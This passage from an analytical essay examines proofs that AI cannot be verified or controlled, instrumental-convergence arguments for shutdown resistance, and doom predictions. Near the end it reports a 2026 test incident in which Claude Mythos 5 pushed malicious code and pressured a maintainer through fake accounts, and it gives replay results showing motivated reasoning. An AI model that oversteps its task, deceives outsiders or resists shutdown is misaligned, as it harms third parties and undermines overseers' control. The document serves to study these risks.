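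The groups also differed in how widely they thought the conclusions applied. Compared with laypeople's ratings, psychologists' were 0.32 points lower, biomedical researchers' were 0.48 lower, ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 higher, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 higher. Peters and colleagues present these as differences for generics alone, but they are probably averages across all three wordings. They are almost identical to the results of a simpler analysis that estimates a single gap for all three wordings. That would be unlikely if they covered only generics, because the gap between psychologists and laypeople was 0.49 points wider for the past tense than for generics. If the figures are averages, psychologists and laypeople differed by only about 0.1 points for generics and by about 0.6 for the past tense.

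On either reading of the figures, the groups disagreed more about past-tense conclusions than about generics. Psychologists took the past tense as a sign that a finding might not extend beyond the people studied, and laypeople mostly didn't. This is a problem for restatement, because "o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025" is also a past-tense claim, and many readers may take it as a fact about language models in general unless the writer adds that it doesn't cover later models.

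The experiment is limited as evidence about AI because its conclusions concerned health and psychology, its participants came from Western countries, and its questions didn't separate how broad a sentence sounded from how much people believed it. The chatbot results are still a reason for care. When asked which wording best reports a solid finding, only 6 percent of the people who chose one picked the bare generic, while ChatGPT-5 picked it 52 percent of the time. A chatbot asked to summarize a dated claim may therefore drop the date and state the claim as a general one.

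### Four kinds of universal claim

People who say that AGI can't be controlled may have quite different grounds for saying so. They may regard it as part of what "AGI" means, or they may have in mind a theorem, a cause, or a run of bad experiences with AI agents. Restating the claim affects it differently in each case, so it helps to ask what the speaker would accept as a counterexample.

Some universal claims are true by definition. For example, "every AGI controls itself" can't be false under Pennachin and Goertzel's definition of AGI. Applied to GPT-6 Astra, the claim becomes "if Astra is an AGI in this sense, then it controls itself". This can't be false either, so we can't learn from it whether Astra controls itself. Popper noted that people can treat a theory's axioms as definitions, and that no observation can then refute them. People may be doing this with a claim about AGI if they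 answer every proposed counterexample by saying that the system isn't really AGI.

A mathematically proved claim needs no list of systems and no date, because the proof covers every system that satisfies its assumptions, including those nobody has built. Applying the claim to a named system requires checking that the system satisfies those assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorems, for example, don't apply to forecasting the weather in a town where some sequences of weather are more likely than others. The order of the quantifiers also matters. "No single key opens every lock" doesn't imply that some lock has no key, and the same distinction applies to the computability proofs about controlling AI.

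Other claims describe a *tendency with a stated cause*, such as "smoking causes cancer". One healthy smoker doesn't refute this claim, because it is understood to hold only when other things are equal. Similarly, metal bars expand by a predictable amount when heated, unless something interferes, such as someone hammering on the ends. But if someone blamed interference for every failed prediction, no result could refute the claim. The remedy is to say in advance what could interfere.

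When we restate a claim about a tendency, we should keep the cause. ARC Prize expected that AI systems might need many more moves than people to solve its games, even when they succeeded. It found that programs that rely on brute force still did, whereas the leading models generally played about as efficiently as people once they had worked out a game's rules. "AI systems waste moves" was therefore false as a universal claim, but "systems that search by brute force waste moves" held up, and it gives us reason to expect the same of a brute-force system released next year. A table of named systems and their move counts would be accurate but would not support that expectation unless it also recorded how each system searched.

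Finally, some universal claims are based only on *patterns in past cases*. Someone who has seen every language model so far fail at a task may say that language models can't do it, without having a theory of why. Replacing that claim with a list of the models that failed loses almost nothing, because those failures were the only evidence for it. "Every model we tested by May 2025 failed" is much less striking than "language models can't", but the speaker never had grounds for the stronger claim. The next model could prove it false even if there were no mistakes in the tests.

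## Proofs that no method can verify or control every system

Several researchers have offered proofs that nobody can control AGI, or that nobody can verify that it is safe. To *verify* a system is to establish in advance what it will do, while to *control* it is to be able to make it act or stop as people intend. For example, someone who runs a program on a ten-second timer controls how long it runs, even if nobody could verify whether it would ever stop by itself.

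### Four senses of control and one impossible order

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes four senses of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- *explicit control*: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway
- *implicit control*: the car stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder
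- *aligned control*: the car guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop
- *delegated control*: the car doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to a gym because it judges that a workout would do them good

Yampolskiy concludes that none of the four can guarantee both safety and control "with 100% certainty". In his argument about explicit control, someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!", and the AI violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. Yampolskiy modeled this on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that some mathematical statements are unprovable.

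The argument applies equally to an army private or a voice-operated lamp, because it doesn't depend on intelligence. No action could carry out the order, so a system's failure to do so is no evidence about how it would respond to "stop the car". A car that answered the order with "I can't act on that" but stopped when told to would be under its passenger's control in every way the passenger cares about. The argument does prove that nothing can obey every possible order, but this is true of both GPT-6 Astra and the lamp, and we learn nothing about either from it.

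The argument also fits badly with Yampolskiy's own example of an easy case, a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which he calls "in every sense fully controllable". The program avoids the paradox only because it accepts no orders. If someone added a "Disobey!" button, the program would count as uncontrollable under the argument, although it would be no harder to manage than before.

For delegated control, Yampolskiy argues from the definition rather than from a paradox: people aren't in control if the AI makes all the decisions. He gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control, the kinds most people would want from a car. He treats each as a compromise between the two extremes that gives up some safety or some control.

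Much therefore depends on the demand for 100 percent certainty, which no bridge or airliner meets. Yampolskiy demands it because he thinks partial safety isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He may be right that the acceptable risk is extremely low, but a small remaining risk doesn't mean there is no control. The paper allows that people could have "safer AI". A popular version of the argument, Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, drops this qualification and concludes that "no version of human control over AI is achievable". An online post, *limits to the controllability of agi*, repeats the paradox with "AGI" in place of "AI". The argument needed no other changes, which suggests that it was never specific to AGI.

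### A program that does harm only if another program stops

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem that rests on the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

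The usual modern proof starts by assuming that someone has a checker, Halts, that is always right. A programmer then writes another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Halts to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. Contrary runs forever if Halts predicts that the program would stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it would run forever. When the programmer gives Contrary its own code, Contrary does the opposite of what Halts predicts, so Halts is wrong about at least one program.

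Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to show that no algorithm can always recognize harmful programs:

1. Suppose that a checker, Harm, can always determine whether a program will harm people when it runs on a given input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and then, if T stops, carries out some procedure that harms people.
3. Running T is harmless in itself, because it is only a calculation, isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops, and otherwise does none.
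4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer also reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

For example, T might check the even numbers from 4 upward and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Harm would then have to correctly decide Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists. It would also have to correctly decide every other question that a programmer could turn into a search of this kind.

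Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable if some strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. No algorithm can do this for every program, because it would have to decide whether any given program would do harm, which no algorithm can do. The result depends on the requirement that harmless programs be allowed to run. Without that requirement, a guard could stop every harmful program by blocking everything. It could also do so by allowing only programs it has proved harmless, though it would then block many harmless programs because it can't prove they are harmless.

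The theorem rules out a guard that makes no mistakes in either direction. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best anyone can achieve is a small but positive error rate, and the theorem allows all of those errors to be false alarms. False alarms are still a problem because they block useful actions, and Alfonseca and colleagues point out that completely isolating a superintelligence would forfeit its benefits. The theorem doesn't establish how many useful actions a cautious guard would have to block, which matters a great deal in practice.

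### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result about *semantic* properties of programs, which depend only on what output a program gives for each input. Every such property is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. For example, no method can decide for every program whether it answers no to every question. Having fewer than 100 lines of code is not a semantic property, and anyone can check it by counting. Rice's proof uses the same trick as HaltHarm, with some other behavior in place of the harm.

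Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to intelligence as well. If being superintelligent is a semantic property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is superintelligent, so people might not know when superintelligence has arrived. The same would be true of AGI if its definition depended only on inputs and outputs.

Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that intelligence depends on more than a program's output. If ChatGPT had taken a year over each reply, people would have thought it less intelligent, even if the replies were the same. Containment may also depend on how a program works. A program could write a secret into its memory, where an observer might read it, then erase it and give an innocent answer. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to such properties, so Fox considers it an open question whether an algorithm could decide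 them.

Fox is right about Rice's theorem, and some definitions of AGI include speed, which is one of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score. But the objection is weaker against the result on containment, because the HaltHarm proof doesn't use Rice's theorem. It needs only the assumption that running T is harmless. Fox's stricter idea of containment casts some doubt on that assumption, since T might write down a secret while it runs.

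A time limit affects decidability more than either definition does. An algorithm can decide whether a program will do harm within its first million steps on a given input by simulating those steps and checking for harm.

### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) the month after the paper appeared. The reply accepts the theorem but denies that it makes work on AI safety hopeless, because engineers study particular programs rather than arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is easy to predict. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

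Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply by adding the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They agree that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in that way. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. It adds that an intelligent system would in any case choose programs likely to finish and to help with its task.

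The assumption looks more realistic now than it did in 2021, because coding agents routinely write and run new programs and would be much less useful if they couldn't. But the ability to run any program is very common. A person with pencil and paper has it, as Alfonseca and colleagues note by quoting Turing, and so does a 1980s home computer, apart from its limited memory. If this ability makes a system impossible to contain, then home computers are impossible to contain too, in the sense that no virus scanner could be right about every program someone might run on them. Their owners manage the risk by choosing what to run, limiting what it can access and turning the computer off if necessary.

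So the theorem covers superintelligence only because a superintelligence would be a general-purpose computer. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people open apps every day and it hasn't happened. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, because machines that learn are harder to predict. That seems reasonable, and CSER also expects complex AI to have unintended consequences. But this is a prediction about machines that learn, and the theorem provides no evidence for it.

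Manuel Alfonseca has extended the conclusion to AGI. According to Yuan (2021), he reasons that an AGI would be equivalent to a human being, and asks whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It surely isn't, but employers, courts and armies manage with much less control than that, so the comparison is more reassuring than he intended.

### The order of the quantifiers

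The theorem about harmful programs has this form:

> For every checker, there is a system that it gets wrong.

People easily mistake this for a different statement:

> There is a system that every checker gets wrong.

Two simple checkers show that the second statement is false. One always outputs "safe" and the other always outputs "unsafe". Any given system is either safe or unsafe, so one of the two checkers is correct for that system.

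| | System A (in fact safe) | System B (in fact unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Checker that always answers "safe" | right | wrong |
| Checker that always answers "unsafe" | wrong | right |

Each row of the table contains a mistake, but each column contains a right answer. A third checker, which answers "safe" for A and "unsafe" for B, is right about both. A list of *n* systems has 2ⁿ possible sets of verdicts, one of which is entirely correct, so for ten systems, one of 1,024 lookup tables is a perfect checker. A perfect table also exists for all the AI systems ever built. Undecidability requires infinitely many cases, which no finite table can cover.

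A problem is decidable if a correct algorithm for it exists, even if nobody knows which table is the right one. So once "safe" has a definite meaning, it is false that GPT-6 Astra's safety is undecidable, however little anyone knows about Astra. Someone who calls it undecidable probably means that nobody knows whether Astra is safe, or that nobody could find out. Either may be true, but Turing's theorem isn't evidence for it.

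A question about a single named system can still be undecidable if it asks for verdicts on infinitely many inputs. HaltHarm is one program, for example, but the question of which inputs lead it to do harm is undecidable. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behavior, and this can be true in the same sense as for HaltHarm. Restating a claim for a named system and a date usually removes the problem, because a model accepts inputs only up to a certain length and can receive only finitely many of them before the end of 2027. A correct table of verdicts then exists again, though it may be unimaginably large.

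Alfonseca and colleagues give an example that shows how a problem can be undecidable in general without any single case being unsolvable. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping of any machine with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers for every number of states, but for each number there is a method that works, and the methods have to get more complicated as the number grows. When the paper appeared, about 40 machines with five states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

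### What mathematics can show about one system

A true statement about a named system may be *unprovable* from a particular set of axioms. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and is simple enough for a computer to list leaves some statements that nobody can prove or refute from it. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), by Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson, gives a concrete example, a Turing machine with fewer than 8,000 states that presumably runs forever. The standard axioms of set theory are the usual foundation for nearly all of mathematics, but if they are consistent, nobody can use them to prove that this machine runs forever.

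If a programmer added a harmful last step to this machine, as in HaltHarm, the result would be a specific program that is presumably harmless, but that nobody could prove harmless from the standard axioms. This is about as close as mathematics comes to an "unverifiable" named system. But unprovability is always relative to some axioms, so a mathematician who accepted stronger ones might be able to complete the proof. Yedidia and Aaronson also designed the machine specifically so that whether it stops depends on whether certain axioms are consistent, and nobody has shown that the safety of any working AI product depends on a question like that.

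The cost of checking is a more ordinary obstacle. If a system takes an input of L bits and always stops, a checker can settle whether it ever does harm by trying all 2^L inputs. For a message of 40 characters, at 8 bits each, L is 320 and there are

2³²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁶ inputs,

compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A checker that sees only the outputs has no shortcut, because if it skips a single input, the system might do harm on exactly that one. But a checker that can read the code may do much better. A program that doubles whole numbers never gives an odd answer, and nobody has to try every number to know it. The cost of checking therefore depends on how people build the system.

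### Systems built for checking

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can verify an arbitrary AI. They propose that developers start with a few components proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Developers can build an unlimited number of systems this way, all of which will have the property. For example, a neural network with a fixed number of layers, each doing a fixed amount of arithmetic, always finishes its calculation.

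They also propose a filter. Suppose people have written a *judge*, a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The judge checks each answer as the AI produces it, so nobody has to try 2^L inputs in advance. If the judge rejects an answer, the system returns a stock reply known to be acceptable.

The guarantee depends on how good the judge is, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing one is the main difficulty. In their easy example, a model estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and the filter keeps the number between 0 and 1. Judging whether an answer will harm anyone is much harder. For a chemistry answer, for instance, the judge might have to predict what the reader will do with it.

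A language model adds to its answer one piece at a time until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so developers cap the length. But an agent runs the model repeatedly, and that outer loop may have no cap. A judge that approves each output separately can also miss harm that comes from several outputs together, such as ten innocent-looking emails that each contain one character of a password. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that, after a set number of steps, forces the whole system into a final state it can't leave. They would limit the number of final states to about 32 so that specialists could study each one.

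The paper appeared in a journal under a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). But halting alone doesn't make alignment decidable. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs another program T for *n* steps, does harm if T has stopped by then, and ends. This program halts for every *n*, but whether any *n* makes it do harm depends on whether T ever stops, which is the halting problem. To make the question decidable, designers also have to limit the size of the input. Real systems have such limits, so the proposal still holds with this addition.

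### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that checking a fixed system isn't enough, because an AGI will modify itself. He concedes that exhaustive search can decide whether any specific, fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may be too long to finish. His example is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for anyone to go through. But he argues that a guarantee for AGI has to hold for whatever configuration the system turns itself into next. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can determine, for every possible safety condition, whether the condition holds in all finite configurations.

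For his main result, he treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He assumes, among other conditions, that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. He proves that under these conditions no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next step will change whether it is safe. He concludes that nobody can certify a system as permanently safe until it has stopped changing what it does, and he says it is no longer general by then.

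The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, as his own example shows. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the self-modification deletes every answer except the one for input 0. No program answers every input after that step, so anyone who knows that a program is safe beforehand can correctly predict that it will be unsafe afterward. The theorem still holds for this rule, but only because no algorithm can tell which programs were safe before the step, whereas his conclusion is about programs already known to be safe.

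For other systems, the answer is always favorable. Suppose an AI keeps learning new skills, but all its outputs pass through a fixed filter that it can't alter. However much the AI changes, it never loses the property that the filter enforces. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem doesn't apply if designers restrict self-modification enough, but he counts the restriction as a loss of generality.

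This follows from how he defines AGI, as a system that can both run any program and modify itself in an open-ended way. Any limit on self-modification that makes a system easier to certify also makes it less of an AGI by his definition, so "no AGI can be certified as permanently safe" is nearly true by definition. Other definitions don't require self-modification. A system whose code never changed could outperform people at most paid work, as OpenAI's Charter requires. With a good enough memory, it could also score 100 percent on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues.

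In a claim about named systems, each version of a model that a developer releases counts as a new case, as with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. That works less well for a system that rewrites itself every hour. Gumbau Mezquita points out that such a system will act for a while before anyone has checked its latest version, unless it must wait for each check to finish. This problem doesn't depend on undecidability, and it would be serious for any system that changed faster than people could test it.

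He also proves that an evolving system can fool any method that examines a finite set of inputs and approves every system that passes. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on the test inputs and badly on all others. The construction relies on knowing the tests in advance. If testers draw inputs at random and keep them secret, a system that misbehaves on 1 percent of inputs has only a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent chance of passing 500 tests. Random testing is much less likely to catch a system that misbehaves only when its input contains one rare phrase.

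He also doesn't think a second AGI could solve the problem by supervising the first. A supervisor able to predict everything the first AGI might do would be just as hard to certify, and so would a supervisor of the supervisor. But a supervisor doesn't have to predict everything. It could be a cautious guard that blocks any action it can't confirm is safe. Such a guard could be much simpler than the system it supervises, though, as before, it would block some harmless actions.

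### A task that defeats a particular system

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a result that does apply to one system at a time. They show that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- *accuracy*: it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know"
- *trust*: a certain group of people assume that it is accurate
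- *human-level reasoning*: it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution

The simplest version of the proof concerns a deterministic system A that always finishes. A programmer uses A's own code to write a program G, which runs A to check whether G always stops. G then runs forever if A outputs "yes" and stops if A outputs anything else. An accurate A can't output "yes", because then G would run forever, or "no", because then G would stop. So it outputs "don't know", and G stops. People who trust A can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A can never output that answer.

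If developers then train a new version of A that recognizes G, a programmer can use that version's code to write another program that defeats it in the same way.

Like the halting theorem, this result has the form "for every checker, there is a program that it can't get right". Here the AI is the checker, whereas in the containment proof it is the system that someone else is checking. For any one such system, some trivial checker gives the right verdict. This result still applies to any particular checker, because the proof shows how to write a program that the checker can't get right.

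The recipe works even on a system that makes mistakes. A fails to solve the problem whether it gives a wrong yes or no about G or answers "don't know". Accuracy matters because it lets people work out what G will do without running A. GPT-6 Astra is far from accurate in this sense, since it often guesses when it doesn't know. But with its random choices fixed and a time limit, it too would be unable to answer correctly about the program written to defeat it, and nobody needs to run a test to establish this.

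Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof from stopping to safety, for a system A that always finishes and does no harm itself. G runs A to check whether G is harmless. If A outputs yes, G does something harmful, and otherwise it does something harmless. An accurate A therefore never clears G, even though G is harmless. In any plan to have one AI check code that another writes, a checker that is never wrong will fail to clear some harmless programs.

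The argument also has a version with a time limit, which avoids the objection that real computers are finite. For any number of steps, say a trillion, there is a program that people who trust A can prove, in a few lines, will not stop within that time. The question is decidable, but A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost a trillion steps itself.

Such a failure need not reflect a lack of intelligence. Consider the sentence "Ada will never say that this sentence is true." If Ada says that it is true, she makes it false. So if she is always accurate, she never says so, and the sentence is true. Anyone else can point this out, but Ada can't say it without being wrong, even if she understands it. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior overall. Their result counts against a claim to have built AGI only if the definition requires success at every task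 that a person can do.

The failure also has little to do with whether people can control the system. A system that can't answer a question about G may still stop when its operators tell it to.

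## Predictions about loss of control, restated for named systems

Most people who warn that AGI can't be controlled are making a prediction rather than relying on a theorem. They predict that capable systems will resist control, or that control will eventually fail. Their reasons are premises about the world, so evidence about actual systems can count for or against them.

### Instrumental convergence

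In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so unless its designers took precautions, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. It would also try to get more computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so agents with different final goals are likely to share them. For example, an agent that makes paper clips and one that cures malaria both need electricity. Bostrom's list of such aims includes staying in existence, keeping one's current goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources.

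As a prediction about control, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some goal.
2. For most goals, staying on and having more resources would help.
3. The system is capable enough to recognize this and act on it.
4. Nothing in its goals or training counteracts the tendency.

Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that the system would *try* to resist control. Whether it would succeed depends on what it can affect. The first premise also doesn't apply to some systems, such as a program that translates one sentence and stops, though it does apply to agents that work on a task for days.

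Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the second premise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their theorems apply to simplified environments in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that always takes the best option will stay on, although no assignment rewards staying on for its own sake. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the agent would avoid shutdown under 99 percent of the assignments.

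This result gives every assignment of rewards equal weight, much as the no-free-lunch theorems give every problem equal weight. Developers don't choose rewards at random. If they succeed in training a system to stop on request, they have picked one of the 6 assignments, and the other 18 don't matter. The theorem therefore supports few conclusions about real systems without a further premise about which goals training produces. The count also treats shutdown as a single outcome, but an agent might care about what happens after it is off, such as whether its owner finishes the work. If shutdown led to three different outcomes, the agent would accept it in half of the assignments.

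J. Dmitri Gallow raised a broader doubt in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random, and found that it would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that keep more options open. He found no general bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that the biases he did find support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe weakly at best. He and Turner agree that keeping options open is useful, so they mostly disagree about how often, in real decisions about shutdown or resources, one choice keeps more options open than another.

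Instrumental convergence is a claim about a tendency and its cause. One obedient agent wouldn't refute it, because Omohundro allowed that precautions could counteract the tendency. Testing the claim would require specifying in advance which precautions should work and which shouldn't.

### Superintelligence built with current techniques

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a prediction that covers fewer systems. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die.

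This claim applies to superintelligence built with a particular method and state of knowledge, regardless of the company or model. It would not cover a superintelligence built after a century of progress in understanding AI. Yudkowsky had made a similar reservation in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, where he said he was not calling the problem impossible in principle, though he thought people would fail to solve it in time. The claim is therefore compatible with some AGI being controllable.

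The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't write a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's behavior scores well, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers.
2. A system trained this way ends up with goals that only partly overlap with what its developers wanted. Evolution, similarly, selected people for passing on their genes, and people invented contraception.
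3. A superintelligence with such goals would have no need for people, and would want resources that people depend on.
4. It would win any conflict with them.
5. Developers get only one real attempt, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who reviewed the book in 2025, thought the comparison with evolution was weak. Unlike evolution, developers can watch a system in many situations, including ones they designed to elicit bad behavior, and change it when they dislike what they see. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system can behave well in tests for reasons that no longer apply once it is too powerful for anyone to stop.

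The fifth premise is just as important. In a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that it relies on a sudden jump in capability. If capability grows gradually, developers can learn from many systems that are slightly too weak to be disastrous. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some system must still be the first one able to win. But developers can learn more about that system from its predecessors if they are similar to it, and gradual growth makes them more similar.

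No superintelligence exists, so nobody can test the prediction directly. If people built even one with current techniques and survived, that would refute the prediction, but if it came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. The second premise is easier to study, since researchers can check whether today's training gives models aims that their developers didn't want. The phrase "anything remotely like" needs a limit. Otherwise, if a superintelligence were harmless, a defender could reply that its training was not remotely like that of 2025.

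### Failure in the long run

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of Forrest Landry, predicts that any method of controlling AGI would fail in the long run. Ellen also asks people to define "AGI", "control" and "stay safe" before they argue about whether control is possible. This is good advice, because "control" might mean that a machine lets people turn it off, or that something corrects all its side effects on the world, which is far harder. Ellen's own definitions are roughly these:

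- *AGI* is machinery that learns across many domains and is self-sufficient, so that it can maintain and replace its own parts without people.
- *Control* is a repeating loop: detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare that with what is wanted, and correct the difference.
- AGI *stays safe* if the chance that it eventually causes human extinction remains below some agreed limit.

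Ellen argues that no control loop can track every effect that such complex machinery has on an even more complex world. Some of the effects it misses will help the machinery's parts survive and multiply, so those parts will become more common through a process like natural selection, without any machine planning it. Machines and people also need different conditions. Making chips, for example, requires melting silicon at over 1,400°C. Ellen concludes that the machinery would gradually change the planet until people couldn't live on it. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

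The first step is true, but it is also true of everything people control. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without tracking the path of every air molecule. Ellen accepts that control is always incomplete and that the control available only has to exceed the control needed, but doesn't estimate either amount.

The step about selection requires that the parts vary, that their copies inherit the differences, and that nothing removes the harmful variants faster than they spread. Critics reply that a well-designed AGI would notice the problem and prevent it. Ellen answers that any system of checks would miss some harmful variants, and that those would be the ones to spread. The human body offers some support to both sides. It usually suppresses competition among its trillions of cells for decades, but many people eventually get cancer.

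Different needs don't always lead to conflict. A steelworks keeps molten metal a short distance from its workers, and machines could expand into space. Ellen replies that enough machines would stay on Earth to do the damage. That may be so, but it makes extinction possible rather than inevitable.

Ellen distinguishes two conclusions that people often confuse. The weaker one is that nobody can guarantee the risk stays below a given limit, and the stronger one is that extinction becomes practically certain over time. Limits on detection and correction support the weaker conclusion much better than the stronger one. Neither is about existing products, since every current model depends on people for chips, power and repairs, and so isn't AGI in Ellen's sense. Without a deadline, no period of safety could refute the stronger conclusion. Landry's estimate supplies a deadline, but nobody alive today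 will be able to check it.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, an AI model acted against outsiders in ways its operators hadn't intended. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the test 122 times across seven models, including 43 times with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

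The conditions were unusually permissive. The institute gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within its limits. The instructions also didn't specifically prohibit deceiving people or misusing the internet.

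In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 percent) included unsanctioned actions, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

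Whether this was a loss of control depends on what "control" means. The institute could stop the agents, and it ended every run within an hour of the first alert. But it had failed to keep Mythos 5 on task, and the unsanctioned actions had begun three days before anyone noticed. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the common failure in this and several similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. On that view, the test setup was at fault as well as the model.

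The incident gives some support to instrumental convergence. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and UK AISI thinks deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. However, the agents didn't try to break out of their isolated environment or attack the institute's systems. The incident provides little evidence about resistance to shutdown, since the operators ended the runs from outside without needing the agents' cooperation.

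### Replays and newer models

One possible explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, as it often wrote in its reasoning. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the incident with simulated responses in place of the real internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

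With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25.

So a simple factual mistake can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. For example, it argued that a genuine exercise would never target a stranger, so the maintainer must be simulated. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified favored the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. This is fairly strong evidence of a bias, although a model's written reasoning may not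 reflect what caused its behavior.

The researchers also tested eight models on 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Share that tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
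| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

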